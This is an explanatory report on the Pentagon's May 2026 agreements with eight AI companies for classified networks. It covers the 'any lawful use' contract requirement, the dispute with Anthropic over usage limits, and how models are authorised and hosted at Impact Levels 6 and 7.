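# The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with AI companies for classified networks

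## What the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with American technology companies to run their artificial intelligence on its classified networks. That morning it named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and within hours it added Oracle. The department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, already offered its staff commercial AI models for unclassified work through a platform called GenAI.mil.

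Anthropic was not on the list. In February, its model Claude was still the only one available on the military's classified systems, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran on unclassified ones, Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon began replacing it. The replacement was nearly complete by September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

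Four terms recur in the dispute. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A usage policy is a supplier's contractual list of prohibited uses of its model. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because of how its maker trained or filtered it. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT replies that it can't help when asked to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A lawful-use clause is a contract term that lets the Pentagon use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. A usage policy restricts the customer by contract, while a refusal happens in the software, so a model may refuse a military user's request even when the contract permits it.

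### The press release and its revision

In its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department wrote that the companies would deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for Secret data and for the most highly classified systems. The AI is meant to help military personnel combine information from many sources, understand situations better, and make decisions. The department grouped the work under warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (roughly, office work), the headings of the AI strategy it had adopted in January.

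The release's wording is general enough to cover very different jobs, and it neither confirms nor rules out the following examples. *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), from the trade outlet DefenseScoop, quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She called the Pentagon "a world of paper" and expected the models to help with forms, briefing packs and talking points. The Associated Press's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) cites a wider range of examples from her colleague Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Toner mentioned predicting when a helicopter needs maintenance, but also looking through surveillance feeds for potential targets.

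The department also promised to build "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Vendor lock occurs when a customer has built so much around one supplier's product that leaving has become slow and expensive. Near the end of the announcement, the department wrote that American leadership depends on "capable model developers that enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for the department's missions. That line does not mention Anthropic, but it very likely refers to the company.

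After the Friday morning announcement, the Pentagon technology chief's office posted on X that Oracle had "officially agreed to join the list", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) also reports that Oracle was added after the announcement. The department then revised its morning release (War Department, 2026), changing "seven" to "eight" and adding Oracle's name to the end of two lists. It changed nothing else, so it did not explain in the release what Oracle would supply or why the company joined late.

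Both versions call all the companies "frontier" AI companies. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced an earlier round of contracts, it said that frontier companies "lead development of the most advanced AI models" (CDAO, 2025). That description fits OpenAI and Google but fits Oracle and Reflection poorly. Oracle's role in the agreements is to rent out computing, and Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released a model, as TechSpot pointed out.

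### "Lawful operational use" and "any lawful use"

In its release, the Pentagon described the agreements as "for lawful operational use". Most press accounts used a broader phrase. The New York Times referred to the military's "any lawful use" standard, in a passage that Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth two months later (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

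Taken literally, "for lawful operational use" only describes what the military intends to do with the systems, so a contract could include the phrase and still forbid some legal uses. A company that agrees to "any lawful use", however, can no longer rely on its own usage policy to forbid something legal. The department did not define "operational", which might narrow the permission further or might add nothing.

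Decent evidence suggests that the broader phrase is closer to what the Pentagon obtained. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, said at a Washington conference days later that the eight companies had promised to let the Pentagon use their tools "for all lawful use cases" (Defense One, *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). The clause OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* permits use "for all lawful purposes", followed by language on human control and testing. Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Doina Chiacu of Reuters, citing the news site The Information. For Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, NVIDIA and Reflection, Michael's description is almost the only evidence. Warren's letter also gives the broad reading,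 but she added the word "all" herself, before the quoted phrase "lawful operational use".

An agreement with a lawful-use clause can also include other terms. A person familiar with one company's agreement told AP that it called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. AP did not name the company. Whether such wording adds anything to what the law already requires depends on the exact text.

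Kahn thought the department had been smart to put the word "lawful" up front, given the anxiety about military AI that spring. But Warren wrote that a standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to civil liberties violations and civilian harm, because the law permits much of what people are worried about.

### What the Pentagon did not disclose

The department published no contract text, prices or delivery dates. Breaking Defense noted that the announcements included no start date for the models and did not make clear whether the companies were being paid.

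It was unclear whether all eight companies had signed contracts. The Pentagon announced that it "has entered into agreements" with all eight, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract while others were still finalising details. OpenAI told AP that its agreement was the one it had announced around the start of March. A Reflection spokeswoman quoted by TechSpot called her company's deal a "shared understanding" and "a first step", which sounds more like a statement of intent than a purchase. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and AP could not establish whether the new agreements changed much for them.

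The outlets also disagree about whether the technology had clearance to run. Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AIs "are now approved" for both network levels. DefenseScoop found it unclear whether all of them had full authorisation or some were still on a fast track towards it, and Pentagon spokespersons did not answer its questions. DefenseScoop's reading seems safer, given what the spokesperson had said about unfinished contracts. The fast track does seem to exist. According to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026), newer suppliers said that getting onto secret and top-secret systems now took less than three months, down from 18 months or more.

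Warren's letter of 6 July is a fair list of what outsiders still did not know. She asked for the full terms with each company, the reasons for any differences between them, and how the department had chosen its suppliers, Reflection in particular. She also asked whether the department had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic in February. If it had, that would cast doubt on the Pentagon's insistence on one standard for everyone. She set a deadline of 20 July.

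The Intercept has since obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. It described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The only agreement for classified networks among them was OpenAI's, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the others.

### Michael's reasons for wanting several suppliers

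Michael said on CNBC on the day of the announcement that the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said that this one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted", so the department had found several partners.

Michael had told the longer story in March on the All-In podcast. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a January raid, Anthropic asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether the model had been used in the operation. Anthropic described the inquiry as routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access to Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Michael recalled thinking, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation, with American lives at risk.

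That sentence contains two worries that call for different remedies. Having several suppliers is a good remedy for an outage or a supplier's sudden exit, and few people would dispute that. At the conference, Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and could not simply switch on others, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. More suppliers help with refusals and usage policies only if the new ones will do what the old one would not, so eight companies with Anthropic's limits would have left Michael with the same problem. The lawful-use clause therefore matters more to the May agreements than the number of signatories does.

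It also means that wanting a variety of suppliers doesn't justify excluding Anthropic, because a ninth supplier would have made the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them. Staff and contractors who worked with the military told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. Michael justified the exclusion in the other half of his CNBC answer, which was about how the company wanted to work. The New York Times, as Warren quotes it, reported that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way.

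There were also more ordinary reasons to want a choice of models. Michael told CNBC that the companies train on somewhat different data and that the department would use each model for what it does best (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*). Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told Nextgov/FCW, in remarks carried by Defense One, that the best model for writing code may not be the best for supply chains or targeting, and that the leader in any of these may change within six months. In his view, officials wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". Oracle has an interest in that outcome because it sells the computing that such models run on. Kahn added that people who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that none of them is always right.

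On CNBC Michael also divided the suppliers into three kinds:

- Proprietary-model companies keep their models to themselves and sell access. OpenAI and Google belong here, and so does SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the maker of Grok.
- Open-source companies release models that others can download and run without them. Michael called this "a new effort" for the department and said that he wanted an American alternative to the Chinese open models that many companies had taken up. NVIDIA and Reflection are the two on the list.
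- Infrastructure companies supply the computing on which the models run. Michael named Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, hours before Oracle made a third.

The division is rough, since Google also runs a large cloud business and NVIDIA is better known for its chips, but it is useful because it reflects how much control a supplier keeps. A company can go on changing how its model behaves if it hosts the model itself, but mostly loses that ability if it hands over a downloadable model.

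### The July 2025 prototype agreements

The May agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX followed from contracts awarded the previous summer, and the break with Anthropic grew out of the same round. On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model is given a goal and tools and carries out a series of steps on its own. OpenAI had already won its award in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Google was to provide technology including AI agents and its chips for training models.

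The $200 million is a ceiling, and the sums on public record for OpenAI are far below it. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the outset and expected the project to finish in July 2026. When the public contract record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, was last updated on 31 March 2026, the total commitment was still about $2 million and the end date had moved to June 2027. These figures suggest that the contract is not paying out quickly, although Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had taken the original short schedule as a sign that it would, unlike many contracts with huge headline figures.

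In 2025, usage policies still applied. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses under the contract had to be consistent with the company's policies, "which prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". The lawful-use clauses of 2026 were meant to replace this arrangement.

In the released text of the four agreements, the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts also provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on operational missions and threats. In return, the companies would comment on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google also agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI and to lead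 seminars on "responsible AI".

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulations of real situations. The companies would also run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict what might go wrong with future models, so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". The aim of this collaboration was "iterative refinement" of the models for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

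Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She thought the terms cast doubt on the firm lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later drew. The published passages support her first claim better than her second. They commit the companies to close joint work, and the text Anthropic signed includes the phrase "autonomous systems". But that phrase covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets, and the passages The Intercept quoted do not show what anyone built. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected in particular to the forecasting exercises. She sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting on the risks of their own products and would prefer independent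 assessors.

Later amendments to the agreements list additional deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over one of these amendments, extending the work to classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI reached follow-up agreements.

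## The January 2026 strategy and its lawful-use requirement

The lawful-use clause became general Pentagon policy on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of the defence agencies (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

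The Pentagon was already making this demand a few months before the January memorandum. In fall 2025 it began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil with Anthropic, and it told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth seems to have taken a demand his department was making in at least one negotiation and applied it to every supplier. That account seems more accurate than the one Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, gave in an article for Lawfare, which traced the whole conflict to the memorandum.

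### "AI-first" as a set of orders

Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. By this he meant more than adding AI to existing work. Staff should ask how they would have designed a process if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way. Most of the memorandum turns this into orders with deadlines, beginning with seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in three areas:

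- **Warfighting.** Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- **Intelligence.** Open Arsenal shortens the path from technical intelligence to a usable weapon, with the aim of taking "hours not years". Project Grant is about deterrence, which Hegseth wanted to change from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He did not explain what that involves.
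- **Enterprise operations.** GenAI.mil puts commercial models in the hands of three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels". Enterprise Agents works out how to build and deploy agents for office work quickly and securely.

The order to cover all classification levels led fairly directly to the May agreements, because the department needed more models it could run on its classified networks.

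Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month. The leaders had six months, until 9 July, to give users a first demonstration. Every military service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects to follow the first seven. Hegseth also gave commanders a financial reason to comply, because the Pentagon's cost-assessment director would review the funding of any exercise or experiment that did not "meaningfully incorporate" AI.

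Hegseth set a target of deploying frontier models within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". According to the evidence in the Anthropic case, the company cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before operational use. The 30 days therefore have to cover new security and performance testing each time, which makes the target demanding. Even the fast track onto classified networks can take nearly three months, although replacing a model with its successor may be quicker.

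The memorandum also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael's office, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. An official who refuses CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Hegseth also called for more reciprocity in security approvals, so that one part of the department accepts an authorisation that another has already granted.

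Hegseth argued for speed because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he meant "alignment" as AI researchers use it, for how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, he was accepting some unreliable behaviour in exchange for speed. He may only have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, he included test and evaluation among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, also favoured speed. But in June, commenting on a later presidential memorandum in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), he warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

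### The order to change the contracts

The lawful-use requirement appears near the end of the strategy, in a single paragraph headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". One of Hegseth's two complaints about commercial models was that some contain ideological "tuning" that keeps them from answering truthfully. He gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity". The R Street Institute, a think tank, raised a question about this in *Tech leader*: "What does objectivity mean when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities?" A benchmark can check a model's answers against known facts, but assessing an adversary's intentions usually requires judgment.

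Hegseth also complained about usage policies, writing that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The 180-day deadline was 8 July 2026.

The requirement is broad, and the paragraph contains no exceptions. "Any contract" would seem to include one with a software company that builds another firm's model into its product, as Palantir did with Claude. The paragraph does not say, for example, whether officials had to reopen contracts already in force. Hegseth also did not mention models refusing requests, so it is unclear whether "usage policy constraints" covers a model's training as well as contract terms.

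The standard wording might settle this, but the department had not released it by February, when Inside Government Contracts published *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Warren was still asking for the companies' terms two days before the July deadline.

In June President Trump extended part of the idea to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". As far as the law permits, officials must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they may grant waivers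 of up to a year.

The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, takes this to mean ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. That was probably the intention, but the text doesn't go quite that far. Trump's wording refers to a supplier's capability to stop or alter a system, and it isn't clear that a written usage policy gives a supplier that capability. Tillipman told Breaking Defense that she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause".

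### The earlier principles and what remains of them

"Responsible AI" already had a meaning at the Pentagon. On 21 February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which made it the first military in the world to do so, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI*. The Department of Defense reaffirmed them in a 2021 memorandum:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
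- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how a system works, and its methods and data sources are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness for them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

These are mainly duties that the department places on itself. The two requirements in Hegseth's paragraph concern what suppliers may build into their models or write into their terms, and the paragraph contains nothing about human judgment, auditing or switching systems off. Both texts call for models that give unbiased answers, although Hegseth was concerned with bias that developers introduce on purpose.

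The principle of reliability is the hardest to reconcile with the new clause. It calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", as quoted in Mobility Engineering's *DOD Plans for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, while the clause allows any lawful use. The two can still coexist if the contract permits every lawful use but the department approves a model for one task at a time, after testing it on that task. But then the department alone decides where a model is good enough to use, and a supplier that disagrees has no contractual right to object.

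Hegseth did not repeal the five principles, and they appear to remain in force, but how much they affect practice is less certain. He ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum. Because the principles are department policy, the Barrier Removal Board can probably waive requirements based only on them.

The rules on autonomous weapons are more firmly established in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which includes guidelines for reducing the chance that such weapons fail and attack unintended targets. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the 2023 revision also added ethical principles that new weapons programmes must follow. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. Trump did revoke President Biden's national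 security memorandum on AI and the guidance issued under it.

Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the June memorandum. Shanahan largely agreed, because the memorandum emphasises testing and control. That reassurance does not apply well to Hegseth's memorandum, which contains much less about either.

### Whether a supplier should be able to set limits

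The argument for the requirement is that publicly accountable officials, rather than companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts for what the military does, while a technology executive answers to a board and investors. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it, according to the court's order. Days later he wrote on X that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the general principle, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

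There is also a practical argument for the requirement. The department now has agreements with eight companies, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to check which models they could use for each task. The lists could also change when contracts were renewed.

A usage policy amounts to a veto only to the extent that the supplier can act when the customer ignores it. Anthropic seems to have been able to do very little, at least during an operation. The court found that the company's limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Ordinary procurement law makes a veto harder still. The lawyer Roland Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause obliges a contractor to keep working while a dispute is unresolved.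 However, many AI contracts are "other transactions", flexible agreements outside most procurement rules, in which the parties negotiate their own disputes procedure.

The best evidence for Hegseth's view is a sworn declaration by Michael about a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander facing an attack might have had to wait for a company's permission, which few militaries would accept. The court treated Anthropic's statement as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. Both descriptions can be true. The military can plan around a fixed limit that both sides know in advance, but an exception that depends on a phone call gives the supplier a say in the operation.

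The argument from democratic authority supports the Pentagon's right to turn down a product whose terms it dislikes, and the court agreed that the department is free to choose its vendor. But the argument does not establish a right to a particular company's product on any terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude if the two sides could not agree. The argument is also weaker while Congress cannot read the contracts, since elected representatives can hardly oversee terms they have not seen.

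Critics reply that limits in defence contracts are normal. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called them "entirely ordinary procedure" and described the "all lawful use" wording as highly unusual. He relied partly on unnamed sources, but other evidence supports a milder version of the claim. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), federal agencies most often buy AI as a commercial product on commercial terms, and the rules restrict the government's power to demand more than is customary in the market. The Pentagon published a guide in August 2025 on negotiating for the intellectual property rights it needs in AI systems. Trope sees a conflict between that patient approach and the threats the department was making within five months.

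Military hardware is a less helpful precedent. The Army and Air Force had trouble maintaining the C-17, the F-22 and the C-130J because they had not acquired enough rights to the technical data. Those restrictions affected who could repair an aircraft, but not which missions it could fly. Anthropic's limits are closer to restrictions on missions, so "ordinary" is too strong a word for them if a model is comparable to an aircraft rather than to commercial software, where restrictions on use are familiar.

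The government's conduct suggests it could work within such limits. Commentators at the University of Oxford pointed out that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the July 2025 contract. The Pentagon had also granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those restrictions were in place.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, has also moved away from a lawful-use standard. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* reports that an earlier draft of GSA's AI contract clause gave the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose", without defining the phrase. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA had pulled back from that wording by June. The revised draft limits use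 to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. GSA's clause does not bind the Pentagon, and a civilian office has less need than an army at war to use AI in ways it did not foresee. But the proposal comes from one of the government's main purchasing agencies, which makes it hard to argue that the government cannot accept a purpose limit in principle.

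The other main objection is that the supplier knows where its product fails. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave—their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This argument is strong within limits, and the Pentagon's own principle of reliability rests on the same idea. But Anthropic could not observe how Claude performed on classified work, while the Pentagon and its contractors tested each model on prompts that imitate real tasks. Since each side knew something the other did not, there is good reason for a supplier to disclose known failures and for the military to test for them. Unreliability justifies banning a use only until the model becomes reliable enough, and someone still has to judge when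 that is.

Reliability also explains only part of what Anthropic wanted. The company worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its larger objection to mass surveillance was that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". A more accurate model would make that problem worse. The objection is a political judgment about what the law should forbid, and technical expertise gives a company no special authority on such questions. Hegseth's argument is strongest here, though it depends on Congress being willing to update the law.

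Both sides may have put too much weight on contract wording. Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI, which accepted a lawful-use standard, could constrain the military more than Anthropic's written limits would have, because OpenAI keeps control of the cloud systems and safety software around its models. She sees a more serious failure in the government buying AI without securing enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards. If the Pentagon's real fear is that a model will stop working during an operation, a clause permitting every lawful use does little to prevent that. Trump's June order against suppliers having the ability to disable or alter a system addresses that fear more directly.

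## Secret and Top Secret networks, and the cloud companies that run them

How much a supplier can see, alter or switch off depends largely on where its model runs and who operates the computers. For classified work, the computers often belong to a cloud company, which rents out processing power and storage in data centres set aside for the government. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are in the May agreements mainly because they run these data centres.

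### What the Impact Levels allow

The Pentagon grades a cloud by Impact Level, which reflects how sensitive the data in it may be and how much harm would follow if someone leaked or altered that data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, defines the levels in two guides from January 2025. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) is for the companies, and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) is for the military offices that use their clouds. Both contain the same four levels:

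| Level | Data it may hold | Who may share the hardware | How military users reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone, including commercial customers | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Other customers, behind strong software barriers | Mainly NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies only | Mainly NIPRNet |
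| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies only, on dedicated equipment in approved facilities | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, or another approved circuit |

Controlled unclassified information is material that is not classified but that law or policy still protects, such as health records and export-controlled technical data. There used to be six levels. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 but kept the old numbers, which left gaps in the numbering.

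A high Impact Level does not guarantee that a service will stay running. DISA leaves any special availability requirement to the contract between the military office and the cloud company. The contract therefore has to address Michael's worry about a model going down during an operation.

Neither guide contains an Impact Level 7. DISA wrote that missions above Secret follow other policies, and that the intelligence community offers approved clouds for them. DISA once included a section on such clouds, headed "Beyond Level 6", but deleted it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). But people in the field use "IL7" for the level above 6, which is why Breaking Defense called it a "semi-official term".

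Press accounts of the May agreements disagree about whether IL7 covers Top Secret information. Reuters described the two levels, IL6 and IL7, as "secret and top-secret network environments". But Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote for the German broadcaster DW that both levels handle information only up to Secret. That is true of IL6 but almost certainly wrong about IL7, since a seventh level that also stopped at Secret would have no purpose. Oracle's announcement of the agreement is further evidence that IL7 covers Top Secret, because it lists the grades its government clouds serve as IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6, followed by "Top Secret and Special Access Programs" (Oracle, 2026).

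The Pentagon used "IL7" in its release without defining it, but the label very likely means Top Secret. It is unclear whether it also covers special access programmes, which limit certain secrets to a list of approved people, or intelligence with similar extra restrictions.

An Impact Level applies to a cloud, which users reach over a network. Secret work runs on SIPRNet, and the main network for Top Secret intelligence is the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS). Because the networks are separate, a company that wants to serve both normally has to install its model at least twice, once in a Secret cloud and once in a Top Secret one. Users can bring Secret documents into a Top Secret system but cannot put Top Secret documents into a Secret one.

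### Moving a model into a classified cloud

An Army command that wants to use a model on SIPRNet that so far runs only in a commercial data centre may need two suppliers, the company that trained the model and the company whose cloud will host it. One company can also do both. Google, for example, has its own cloud that works without an internet connection. In May 2025, a Google vice president announced that this cloud had received IL6 authorisation and wrote that Google already had Top Secret accreditation (Palmer, 2025).

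**Security authorisation.** DISA first assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation if it is secure enough for military data. An official responsible for the command's systems then decides whether to accept the remaining risk for the command's particular data and purpose and, if so, grants an "authority to operate". At IL6, the command also needs DISA's approval to connect to SIPRNet, according to STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide*.

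DISA grants provisional authorisation to a specific service rather than a whole company. Software that runs on another company's authorised cloud gets credit for the cloud's protections, but DISA still has to assess the software. This may explain some of the confusion in May over whether the eight companies had clearance. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already had authorised clouds, but those authorisations did not cover every model that might run on them, or any particular command's use of a model.

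At this stage, suppliers give the government much more information than they receive. The cloud company has to disclose where it might store data and which other companies' clouds it relies on. The review includes encryption, access and staff screening. It would take separate testing to determine whether the model gives accurate answers or refuses too many requests.

**Transfer of the weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and together with the software that runs them, they make a working copy of the model. The command cannot download them directly, because DISA requires an IL6 cloud to be a closed environment. Files generally enter a classified network through a guarded gateway that inspects them, or on physical media that cleared staff have scanned. DISA's guides include no special procedure for model weights.

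Before the transfer, the model company can retrain the model, adjust what it refuses and test it as it likes. Afterwards, the closed network has a separate copy, and changes to the commercial version no longer reach it. The copy keeps any refusals the company trained into the weights, but filters that run as separate software are missing unless someone installs them too.

**Hosting.** An IL6 cloud runs on equipment that holds only government work, in a building approved for classified material. The systems the cloud company uses to manage that equipment must also be inside the closed environment. Different federal customers may share machines if software keeps their work separate. Only companies under contract to a federal agency may provide such a cloud. DISA still expects it to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial cloud, which makes it easier to bring in software written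 for the commercial version.

Who can change the system depends on what the command has bought. If the command rents only computing power and installs a model itself, as it could with an open-weight one, it has to maintain the operating system and all the software that runs on it. The cloud company maintains the hardware and the software that divides that hardware among customers. If the command buys a finished service, the supplier maintains the whole system and so has far more opportunity to alter the model. The command is then responsible mainly for its data, settings and user accounts.

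What a supplier can see depends on encryption, staffing and contract terms. DISA wants stored data encrypted with keys that only the Pentagon controls. A technician who copied a disk would get unreadable files, and the Pentagon could make the data unrecoverable by destroying the keys, without the company's help. But a model has to process a prompt to answer it, so the text is normally unencrypted at that moment. Protection then depends more on the closed network and the people who run it. The cloud company's administrators have to be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents. At IL6 they carry tokens that identify them on SIPRNet, according to DISA text on ATO Pathways.

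The cloud company has no rights to the military's data, and DISA forbids it to use that data for anything outside the contract. It could train a model on military prompts only if the contract allowed that. The company keeps its own operating logs for billing, planning capacity and spotting attacks. From these logs it can learn how heavily a command uses the service, even if nobody at the company reads a prompt.

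A model company may see even less if a separate host runs its model. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. A company may learn more if its own cleared engineers help run the service, an arrangement OpenAI has described.

These rules apply only up to Secret. Clouds above that level probably work in a similar way, but DISA's guides do not cover their rules.

**User access.** A soldier or analyst reaches an IL6 system through SIPRNet and normally signs in with a digital credential issued by the Pentagon. The command manages the accounts. A model company can suspend customers who break its rules on its commercial service, but to suspend a user here it would need the command's cooperation or a contract that gave it that role. Many users never deal with the model company's own product. Palantir, for example, designed the screens through which people used Claude and had a large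 part in deciding which data went into each prompt.

**Updates.** When the model company trains a new version, its weights have to go through the transfer again. The command can decline the new version and keep the old one, which it may prefer if its staff have tested the old one thoroughly. On the commercial service, the company can replace a model for every user on a date it chooses.

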